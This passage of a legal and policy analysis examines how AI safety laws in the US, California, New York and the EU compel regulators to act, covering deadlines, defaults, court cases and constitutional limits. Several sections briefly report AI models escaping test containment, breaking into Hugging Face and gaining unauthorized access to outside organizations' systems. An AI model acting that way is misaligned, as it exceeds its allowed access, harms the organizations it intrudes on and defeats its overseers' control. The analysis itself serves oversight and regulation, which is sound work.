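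The bill already contains the trigger fact, so the fix is fairly simple. It could require any developer that reports a loss of control to suspend the affected models until an evaluator confirms that the developer has corrected the failure. It could also require the Under Secretary to publish a decision on further restrictions within 30 days. The bill should define "loss of control" as any case where a model gets around the limits on what it can reach, because the present wording lets developers avoid admitting that a loss of control has happened, and a stronger consequence would make them more reluctant to admit it.

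### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the state laws. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the state attorney general can sue those that don't for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed.

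The law requires little of the state itself. The Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel for incident reports, review developers' reports, and publish an anonymized summary every year from January 2027. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the law's definitions. Neither agency can stop a model. The department's advice could lead to a lower computing threshold, which the FRONTIER Act does not allow for.

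SB 53 was already law when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which nobody has reported in this case. If OpenAI did have to report, it would have been under the deception clause, and within 15 days instead of 72 hours. The federal bill improved on SB 53 by dropping the injury requirement.

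New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish yearly reports. The legislature had passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no official had made a finding. Hochul negotiated that ban out of the law.

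Rep. Trahan's office describes Illinois's SB 315 and these two as closely related state laws on frontier safety, and names all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause, which would override state laws. The clause, Section 9, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents.

Section 9 has no delayed start, so that clause would take effect on enactment, while most of the federal duties would start at least six months later and the duty to hire an evaluator might never start. In the meantime, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that state rules should stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

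Congress could turn pre-emption into a hammer clause:

> Section 9 takes effect when the Under Secretary has issued final rules under section 3 and licensed at least two evaluators.

Developers badly want one national standard, so they would press the Under Secretary to finish the rules and grant the licenses. The default would also be credible, because it only leaves existing laws in place. As with other hammer clauses, the statute would need to set a minimum standard for the rules.

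California's vetoed SB 1047 had a clearer default for a missed regulatory deadline than any later law. It required a state agency to replace the bill's definition of covered models by January 1, 2027. If the agency missed that date, the original definition would remain in force until it acted. Companies would have gained nothing by delaying the agency, and the agency could have moved the threshold in either direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

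### Other proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the government test advanced AI models itself. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up the testing program and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Developers could not release an advanced model without taking part in the program, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

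This resembles drug approval without its most important requirement, that the product pass the tests. A developer only has to submit to the tests and hand over the information that the department requests. If the tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Secretary of Energy would have no duty to keep it off the market. The bill also doesn't explain what happens if the department never sets up the program. Read strictly, it would bar every developer from releasing an advanced model, because none could take part, though a court might well find that absurd and allow the releases.

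Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, Hawley used a hearing to promote a different approach, a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Liability gives developers a reason to be careful whether or not a regulator acts, but victims can usually sue only after they are harmed.

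Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* calls comprehensive. It is still an outline, so it doesn't oblige anyone to act yet. How well it forces regulators to act will depend on how Cantwell's staff word their duties in the bill and what dates they set.

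A separate group of senators negotiated a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By late September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Days later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. Warner would keep trying, according to Belmore (2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

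The House was no faster. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. That opposition also matters for drafting, because if a federal law passed soon, an administration that did not want it would be the first to implement it.

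The table compares the measures whose terms are specific enough to set out:

| Measure | What the regulator must do | Deadline | If the regulator is late | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Issue three sets of rules, open a reporting channel, review developers' reports | 180 days for the rules and the channel, none for the first license | No default, and the duty to hire a licensed evaluator doesn't start | In House committee, September 2026 |
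| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Set up a testing program and send Congress a plan for oversight | 90 days and 360 days | No express default | Sponsors seeking a vote, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Register evaluators and receive their reports | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | The model stays available unless a court blocks it | Leaked October 2026, company promised revisions |
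| California SB 53 | Open a reporting channel, review developers' reports, publish a yearly summary | First summary due January 2027 | No default | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Run an oversight office and publish a yearly report | Yearly | No default | Takes effect January 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | Update the definition of covered models | January 1, 2027 | The definition in the bill continues to apply | Vetoed September 2024 |

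### Who should be able to stop a model?

Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

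Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The case for involving a court rests on fear of political abuse. A Secretary of Commerce who can suspend any frontier model on their own finding could use the threat to punish a company that had criticized the president, or to help a competitor. The developer might lose its customers long before a judge ruled, because under the FRONTIER Act courts ordinarily could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Anthropic has more reason than most to worry. In 2026 it took two of its models offline for everyone after the Trump administration sent it an export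 control directive. It was also fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Another argument for discretion, unrelated to abuse, is that suspending a model that hospitals and banks rely on could itself do serious harm. A Secretary may also know of a better response, such as asking the developer to withdraw one feature. A duty to suspend would rule out that response unless the statute offered a choice of restrictions.

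Critics of Anthropic's draft reply that it guards against only one kind of failure. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the court would not have to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model available. Calvin also argues that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Hashim quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

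The evaluators would be a weak safeguard too, because they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthropic has said that the draft's pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

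The critics have the better argument about the draft, but the fear of abuse deserves an answer. Giving officials discretion is a poor answer, because an official who may ignore a dangerous model may also target a harmless one. A well-drafted trigger limits both kinds of discretion. If the Secretary had to restrict a model when an evaluator reported a specified capability, and could not restrict it otherwise, a president who disliked the developer would have much less opportunity to abuse the power. The president could still pressure whoever licenses the evaluators, so the law would have to assign evaluators to developers by lot or by another method that officials can't easily influence.

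In Anthropic's draft, the model remains available while the government tries to prove its case, so the public bears the risk of every delay. A legislature could reverse this by making a mild restriction start automatically when the evaluator's report arrives, and requiring a court to decide within, say, 21 days whether to continue it. The developer would still get an independent judge, and would have good reason to present its best evidence quickly.

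## How does European Union law bind its own regulator on AI?

The EU's AI Act puts firm duties on the developers of powerful models, but it mostly leaves their regulator, the European Commission (the EU's executive), free to choose whether to act. The Commission may test a model or restrict it, but it doesn't have to do either, even if its own scientific advisers raise an alarm. The Act does require it to publish guidance by set dates, and it has missed at least two of them. In 2015 a court ruled against the Commission for missing a similar deadline in chemicals law, but the overdue rule took another 21 months.

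### What the Commission must do and what it may do

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities "shall be classified" this way. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, so a developer's duties begin without any finding by the Commission.

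According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission must reject the argument if it is poorly supported. If a developer fails to report a model with systemic risk, the Commission "may decide to designate it" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

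| Article | What the Commission must do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 51: classification | Change the computing threshold "when necessary" | Decide when a change is necessary |
| 52: designation | Reject weak arguments for an exception, and keep a public list of models with systemic risk | Designate a model that nobody reported, or one below the threshold |
| 90: alerts from the scientific panel | Inform the AI Board, which represents national governments, before using its powers | Investigate |
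| 91: information | Nothing | Demand documents from the developer |
| 92: evaluation | Consult the Board first | Test the model |
| 93: restriction | Nothing | Request safeguards, or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 112: review | Review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that | Decide whether the Act needs amending |

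The alert in Article 90 looks most like a trigger. The scientific panel that votes on alerts consists of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* gives the voting rule as a simple majority of the members, so an alert needs 31 votes. An alert that passes this demanding test would be hard to dismiss as one researcher's concern.

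Under *Article 90*, the European Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert. The AI Office, which does this work within the Commission, must inform the Board of any measure it takes, but has nothing to report if it takes none. An alert can lead to duties, mostly for the developer, but only if the Commission decides to designate the model. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

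One sentence would turn the alert into a trigger:

> Within 30 days after receiving a qualified alert, the Commission shall either begin an evaluation of the model or publish its reasons for not doing so.

### Stricter duties for AI products

The Act contains a complete action-forcing trigger for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, but not for the models they are built on. Under Article 79, a national authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk "shall" evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority must require the company to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most.

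In July 2026, the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A national authority that has good reason to suspect a violation can ask the AI Office to look into one of these systems. The AI Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. If it finds a violation, it "shall" adopt a decision establishing that violation.

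These clauses prevent the AI Office from ignoring a request, but they leave it several ways to avoid a decision. The amendments don't limit the reasons it may give for refusing, and they set no deadline for finishing an investigation. The AI Office may also close a case by accepting a company's promises, which then become binding. This could fix a problem quickly, but it could also let the Office avoid finding one.

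### The Commission's own deadlines

Companies need guidance to comply with the Act, and much of it has come late:

| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2, 2025 | Published July 10, 2025 |
| Guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk | February 2, 2026 | The Commission missed the date |
| Template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale | February 2, 2026 | The Digital Omnibus replaced it with non-binding guidance, due September 2, 2027 |
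| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 30, 2025 | Still delayed in July 2026 |

Outside experts drafted the code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the law's weak default, the Commission "may" issue common rules instead if the code was not ready by August 2, 2025, the day developers' duties began. The code was due in early May and came ten weeks late, but three weeks before the duties started. This suggests that the start of the duties put more pressure on everyone than the code's own deadline.

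The Commission does not fully control the technical standards because it asked Europe's standards organizations to write them. The April 2025 date comes from that request, not from the Act. A legislature that makes a regulator's rules depend on an outside body's work should expect the regulator to blame that body for delays, and sometimes the body will be at fault.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

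Under the original Act, most of the rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2, 2026, whether or not the standards and guidelines were ready. The fixed date was a little like a hammer clause, because it gave companies a reason to press for the guidance. But they could also press for more time. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause.

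In September 2025 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, opposed a delay and insisted that the standards must be ready, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The Commission proposed a delay two months later.

The Commission's proposal made the rules' start date depend on when guidance was ready. Once the Commission formally decided that adequate standards or other support existed, companies would have six months to comply for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 12 months for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. If the Commission made no decision, the rules would apply anyway on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in products.

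This trigger would have depended on the Commission's own finding. The Commission could have postponed companies' duties by being late with its guidelines, or by doubting that the standards were good enough. The final dates were the best part of the design because they limited any such delay, applying even if the Commission was still undecided.

The Parliament and the national governments dropped the readiness test and adopted the two final dates. The law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies got 16 extra months for stand-alone systems and 12 for AI in products. They keep that time even if the standards arrive early, but another delay to the standards will not by itself move the dates.

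The legislators cited the late standards and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities, as reasons for the change. They did not postpone the Commission's deadline for issuing the high-risk guidelines, but they attached no consequence to missing it or the new 2027 deadlines they gave the Commission. Because they moved the start date when preparations fell behind, companies may reasonably doubt the new one.

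### Suing the Commission

If the Commission misses a legal deadline, Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows an "action for failure to act". A national government or another EU institution must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not "defined its position" within two months, that government or institution has two more months to sue.

Sweden used this procedure over hormone-disrupting chemicals. An EU regulation on biocides, products such as disinfectants and rat poison, required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying these chemicals by December 13, 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and launched a public consultation and an impact assessment, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *EDCs*. Sweden sued the Commission in July 2014. Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Finland and the Council of the European Union supported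 Sweden, according to the Council legal service's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016).

The Commission argued that its draft criteria had drawn scientific criticism and that it needed to assess their effects first. The EU's General Court ruled in *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015) that the Commission had broken EU law. The judges found that the regulation did not require an impact assessment, and that the Commission would have had to meet the deadline even if it did. They called the duty "clear, precise and unconditional", according to Agence Europe's *Endocrine disruptors* (2015).

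Roger (2017), in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, considers the reasoning important even though the failure was obvious. She reads the judgment as a reminder to the Commission that strong private opposition to a rule does not entitle it to change the level of protection legislators chose. The ruling closely matches what Judge Gesell told the EPA in 1981, that a deadline determines how long an agency may keep studying a question.

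The remedy was much weaker than the reasoning. The court could declare that the Commission had failed to act, and the Treaty then obliged the Commission to comply, but the judgment set no new deadline and imposed no fine. The Commission continued its impact assessment. In January 2016 Sweden's environment minister criticized it for still not acting, as the Food Packaging Forum reported in *Sweden disappointed by reaction to EDC court ruling*. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late.

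The biocides regulation also set a default rule. Until the Commission adopted its criteria, certain chemicals already classified as suspected causes of cancer and reproductive harm counted as hormone disruptors. This rule gave the public some protection during the delay but evidently did not make the Commission hurry.

A government could bring the same kind of case over overdue AI guidelines, because the Act says the Commission "shall" issue them by a set date. It would probably lose a case over a dangerous model that the Commission chose not to restrict. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a banana trader sued the Commission for not taking France to court over its import rules. The EU's top court dismissed the case because the Commission had discretion over whether to start such proceedings.

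Private groups have even less chance of forcing the Commission to act. Under Article 265, they can generally complain only about a decision that the Commission should have addressed to them or that concerns them directly, which rules out most lawsuits over missing guidelines. The EU has nothing as broad as the American citizen suit, and ordinary legislation can't change the Treaty's rules on who can sue. But EU environmental law lets qualified organizations ask the Commission to review its failure to act, and then challenge the Commission's answer in court. An AI law could copy that procedure.

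### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

The regulator already had cases to consider. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three organizations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

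Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On October 9 the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The Commission could send its requests without an alert from the panel.

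Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months is not obviously slow for a small team with a new law, but the Act would also have let the Commission send no requests at all, and it sets no date for the next step. If the Omnibus's four-month rule had covered models, and a national authority had asked about the break-ins on August 3, the Commission would have owed it an answer by December 3.

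The companies may also argue that the Act does not apply. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, according to the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Both break-ins happened during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product, which doesn't describe a model's escape from a closed test well.

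The Commission has two better replies. The first is that the exemption's own terms would not cover a tested model that was already on sale. The second, which people familiar with the matter described to Bloomberg, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The second reply fits the text less well, since the exemption covers research without mentioning how well the developer assessed its risks. A drafter who wants an incident to trigger a duty should expressly include incidents during internal testing, because some of the most dangerous ones may happen before a model goes on sale.

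## What constitutional limits do such clauses meet in the United States?

Congress may make a duty depend on an official's finding, and the Supreme Court has upheld such laws since 1892. The Constitution limits who may make the finding and who may sue if nobody makes it. It also leaves most enforcement to the president, which is probably the hardest problem for a drafter. For example, a statutory ban on TikTok took effect on schedule in January 2025, but the government chose not to enforce it.

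### Delegation

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, so Congress cannot hand that power to anyone else. Importers argued that a trigger in the Tariff Act of 1890 did this. The Act let sugar, coffee, tea and hides into the country free of duty. If the president concluded that a country selling them charged unreasonable duties on American goods, the Act made it "his duty" to suspend the exemption, and importers then paid rates that Congress had already set. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court held that the president did not make law by suspending the exemption, because he only determined whether the event that put Congress's decision into effect had occurred.

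A 1922 law also let the president determine the tariff rate, which he could change by up to half to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *J.W. Hampton* (1928) because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

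In *Panama Refining* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a power that Congress had granted without a principle to guide its use. A 1933 law let the president ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", which producers had pumped in excess of state quotas. Congress didn't say when he should use the power or require him to make any factual findings first.

A trigger is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than an open-ended power to act. A clause such as "The Secretary shall restrict a frontier model that can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon" resembles the tariff laws that the Supreme Court upheld, while "The Secretary may restrict any frontier model" resembles the hot oil law that it struck down.

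The latest major case is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, from June 2025. Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural and poor customers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the amount. The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit. The Court voted six to three not to require one, holding that Congress need only make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority.

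The Supreme Court said that an agency needs more guidance when its actions affect the entire national economy than when they settle a narrow technical question. Lower courts may develop this idea further, according to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog. An AI law that lets a regulator withdraw models used by half the country's businesses should therefore describe the danger carefully.

The ruling also helps drafters who worry that technology will change faster than the statute. Congress had described the subsidized service as an "evolving level" that the FCC should update, and the Supreme Court accepted this because Congress had also listed criteria for each update. An AI law could likewise let a regulator raise or lower a computing threshold, as long as the law explained what the threshold was for. The FRONTIER Act only allows thresholds to rise, but the Constitution doesn't require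 that restriction.

### Who may make the finding

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 created an action-forcing trigger for the federal budget by setting deficit limits that fell each year. If the forecast deficit was too far above the limit, the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, specified the necessary cuts, and the president had to order exactly those cuts.

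The Comptroller General was outside the president's control, but Congress could remove him. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that deciding what the Act required in a given year was executive work, which Congress could not assign to an officer it could remove. Under an AI law, the Comptroller General could investigate models and publish the results, but could not make the finding that obliges the Secretary to act.

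The budget law survived because its drafters had expected the challenge and included a fallback clause, which sent the proposed cuts to Congress for a vote if the courts rejected the Comptroller General's role. In 1987 Congress gave that role to the White House budget office, which could avoid cuts by forecasting a smaller deficit. An AI law with an unusual decision-maker should also name a substitute in case the courts reject the first choice.

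Private evaluators raise a different problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Congress then let boards of coal companies propose prices that a government agency could approve, reject or change, and the Court upheld this in 1940. In the 2025 case, the Court allowed a private company to estimate the phone fund's costs because the estimates could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

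An evaluator's report on an AI model could have several legal effects:

| Effect of the report | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|
| The Secretary must decide within 30 days whether to restrict the model | Low, because the evaluator only advises |
| The Secretary must restrict the model unless he or she rejects the report and publishes reasons | Fairly low, because an official has the last word |
| Safeguards listed in the statute apply to the developer immediately | Moderate, because a private finding puts them into force |
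| The evaluator chooses the restrictions | High, because this resembles *Carter Coal* |

Immediate safeguards are attractive because a reluctant Secretary can't delay them. Their best defense is *Field v. Clark*, since Congress writes the rule and the evaluator reports a fact. In 1939 the Court also upheld a law that allowed compulsory tobacco inspection at a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted approved it. But judging whether help is "substantial" takes more discretion than counting votes, and a developer would cite the 2025 ruling on agency approval.

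Treating the Secretary's silence as approval might not solve this. Under its rules, the FCC is "deemed" to have approved a charge if it does nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court accepted that clause because the FCC had already reviewed the figures and set the charge before the 14 days began. The argument for treating silence as approval would be much weaker if nobody in government had read an evaluator's report.

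A drafter could reduce the risk by putting officials in charge at the start. The Secretary would approve the tests and the passing score by rule, assign the evaluator, and keep the power to set a report aside for published reasons. A Secretary who wanted to avoid acting could set aside every report, but a court could review the reasons. The evaluator should also have no financial interest in the developer's competitors, because in *Carter Coal* the Court objected mainly that the private deciders could have interests opposed to those of the companies they regulated.

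### Vague words and major questions

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Stevens & Lee's *The Administrative State* (2025) describes this rule, known as *Chevron* deference, as one of three supports for agency power. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright* (2024).

This both helps and hurts triggers. A judge today would not have to defer to the strained reading of "may" that helped the EPA avoid acting on formaldehyde. But a judge could also reject a broad reading from a Secretary who wanted to act. Courts still generally defer to an agency's reasonable conclusions about facts, such as whether a particular model passed a test.

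"Substantial help" would obviously invite litigation. *Loper Bright* permits Congress to let the Secretary define the term, but a reluctant Secretary might define it so narrowly that the duty never applies. Putting a number in the statute is safer. For example, help could count as substantial if the model at least doubles the share of untrained people who complete a harmless stand-in task. Congress could then let the Secretary make the test stricter but not looser.

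The major questions doctrine is a danger mainly when a regulator takes drastic action under general language. If an AI law required the Secretary to take "such measures as are necessary to prevent catastrophic risk", and the Secretary halted all training above 10^26 operations, a court would probably ask whether Congress had clearly authorized such a large step. A trigger that names the action, such as withdrawing a model from sale, mostly avoids this problem.

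Justice Brett Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *Consumers' Research* describes the major questions doctrine as applying "in the domestic sphere". A government lawyer might argue that the doctrine doesn't cover an order based on national security, but most frontier models are also ordinary commercial products. Regulators who don't want to act can also invoke the doctrine, as the EPA did when it repealed its greenhouse gas finding. Congress could address both problems by specifying that the Secretary shall issue the order "regardless of its economic or political significance".

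### Who can sue before anyone is hurt?

To sue in federal court under a citizen-suit provision, a plaintiff must still have standing under the Constitution. This requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A future injury must be imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance lacked standing because they could not show that the surveillance was "certainly impending" or that they faced a substantial risk of it.

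Small risks spread over many people sometimes count as an injury that gives a group standing to sue. In 2006 the NRDC challenged an EPA rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The D.C. Circuit first dismissed the case because the risk to each person seemed trivial. It reversed that decision after considering lifetime risks, which implied that the rule would give two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members skin cancer.

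The same arithmetic is less helpful for AI. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that would kill one American in 10,000. Each person's extra risk is 1 in 10 million a year, so a group with 500,000 members would expect 0.05 deaths a year. That average is misleading because the group would probably lose nobody but might lose about 50 members at once. A judge could also doubt the 1 in 1,000 estimate, since no test can measure that chance.

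Plaintiffs face another obstacle when they want the government to act against somebody else. Federal law provides that officers "shall" arrest certain immigrants, but in 2021 the Biden administration told them to prioritize some groups. Texas and Louisiana sued, and showed that the policy cost them money. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that the states had no standing to demand more arrests. It added that the answer might change if Congress authorized a defined group of plaintiffs with concrete harms to sue, and authorized judges to order enforcement.

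An AI law could follow that suggestion by naming companies that a model has attacked, such as Hugging Face, and competitors that lose sales to a developer that ignores the rules. It could also require the Secretary to publish each finding. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue for information that a statute entitled them to. A hospital network or a biosecurity researcher with a real use for the finding might sue on the same basis without proving that an attack was imminent.

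### When the president tells the regulator not to act

Congress used to protect some regulators from presidential pressure by letting the president fire them only for misconduct or neglect. President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 without claiming either. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the protection was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that an agency that writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies exercises executive power, so the president must be able to remove its leaders at will.

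Congress therefore can't make an ordinary AI regulator independent of the president. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors, but it relied on the history of central banking, which has no parallel in AI. The limit on independence matters less for the FRONTIER Act, which assigns its duties to the Commerce Department, whose leaders the president could already fire.

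The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists tools that Congress still has, including quorum requirements and supermajority votes. These can stop an agency from acting, but a trigger is meant to make it act. A quorum requirement could even help a president who wanted the agency idle, since firing enough members would leave it unable to decide anything.

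The Supreme Court also left room for bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. Such a testing office could perhaps stay outside the president's control and publish results that embarrassed a Secretary who failed to act. But if its results legally bound the Secretary, a court would probably treat its work as executive, as the Supreme Court did in *Bowsher*.

*Slaughter* is about who may hold an office and does not free the officeholder from statutory duties. In 1836 Congress told an official to settle a dispute with mail contractors and told Postmaster General Amos Kendall to credit them with whatever amount the official awarded. Kendall thought the award too generous and credited only part of it. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Court ordered him to credit the rest and rejected the idea that the president's duty to execute the laws includes a power to forbid their execution.

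A more recent case concerned a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Congress had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to decide whether to license it. The Obama administration opposed the site, and the commission stopped work. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered it to resume. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that a president may not ignore a statutory mandate because of a policy disagreement. But the commission had only about $11 million left, and the money ran out before it reached a decision.

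A president who fires a Secretary for obeying an AI statute gains time, but the duty and any lawsuit over it pass to the next Secretary. The president has much more freedom to decide whether to prosecute or fine a private company. Kavanaugh drew that distinction in the Yucca Mountain case and later wrote the Court's opinion in *United States v. Texas*. A drafter should therefore require the Secretary to make a decision or issue a rule, and avoid relying on a duty to punish.

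### The TikTok ban

Congress feared that China's government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. In 2024 it passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app after January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had sold it. The ban required no official finding to take effect. Violators risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users.

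| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 17, 2025 | The Supreme Court unanimously upholds the law |
| January 18–19 | TikTok goes offline overnight, and Apple and Google remove it from their stores |
| January 20 | President Trump, on his first day in office, orders the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days |
| February 13 | Apple and Google restore the app after receiving letters from the Attorney General |
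| April–September | Trump extends the pause four times |
| January 22, 2026 | A new company, in which ByteDance keeps just under 20%, takes over the American business |

The law allowed one 90-day extension. According to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, the president first had to certify to Congress that a sale was under way. Trump gave no such certification and instead promised not to enforce the law.

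Congress had tried to prevent this by writing, much as in the labor election law, that the Attorney General "shall" investigate possible violations and "shall" pursue enforcement after determining that one had occurred. Attorney General Pam Bondi avoided the second duty by declaring that there were no violations. In letters dated April 5, 2025, published as the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), she told Apple and Google that they had not broken the law and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them. Amazon and Microsoft were also told that they had not broken the law, but they did not receive the waiver.

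Bondi argued that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties over national security and foreign affairs, and that the law was "properly read" not to interfere with them. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, replies that the statute contains no such exception and that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. He also doubts that the waivers would bind a later administration. His reading of the statute is much more convincing, but no court had to decide the question, because it was hard to find anyone with standing to make the Attorney General enforce the law.

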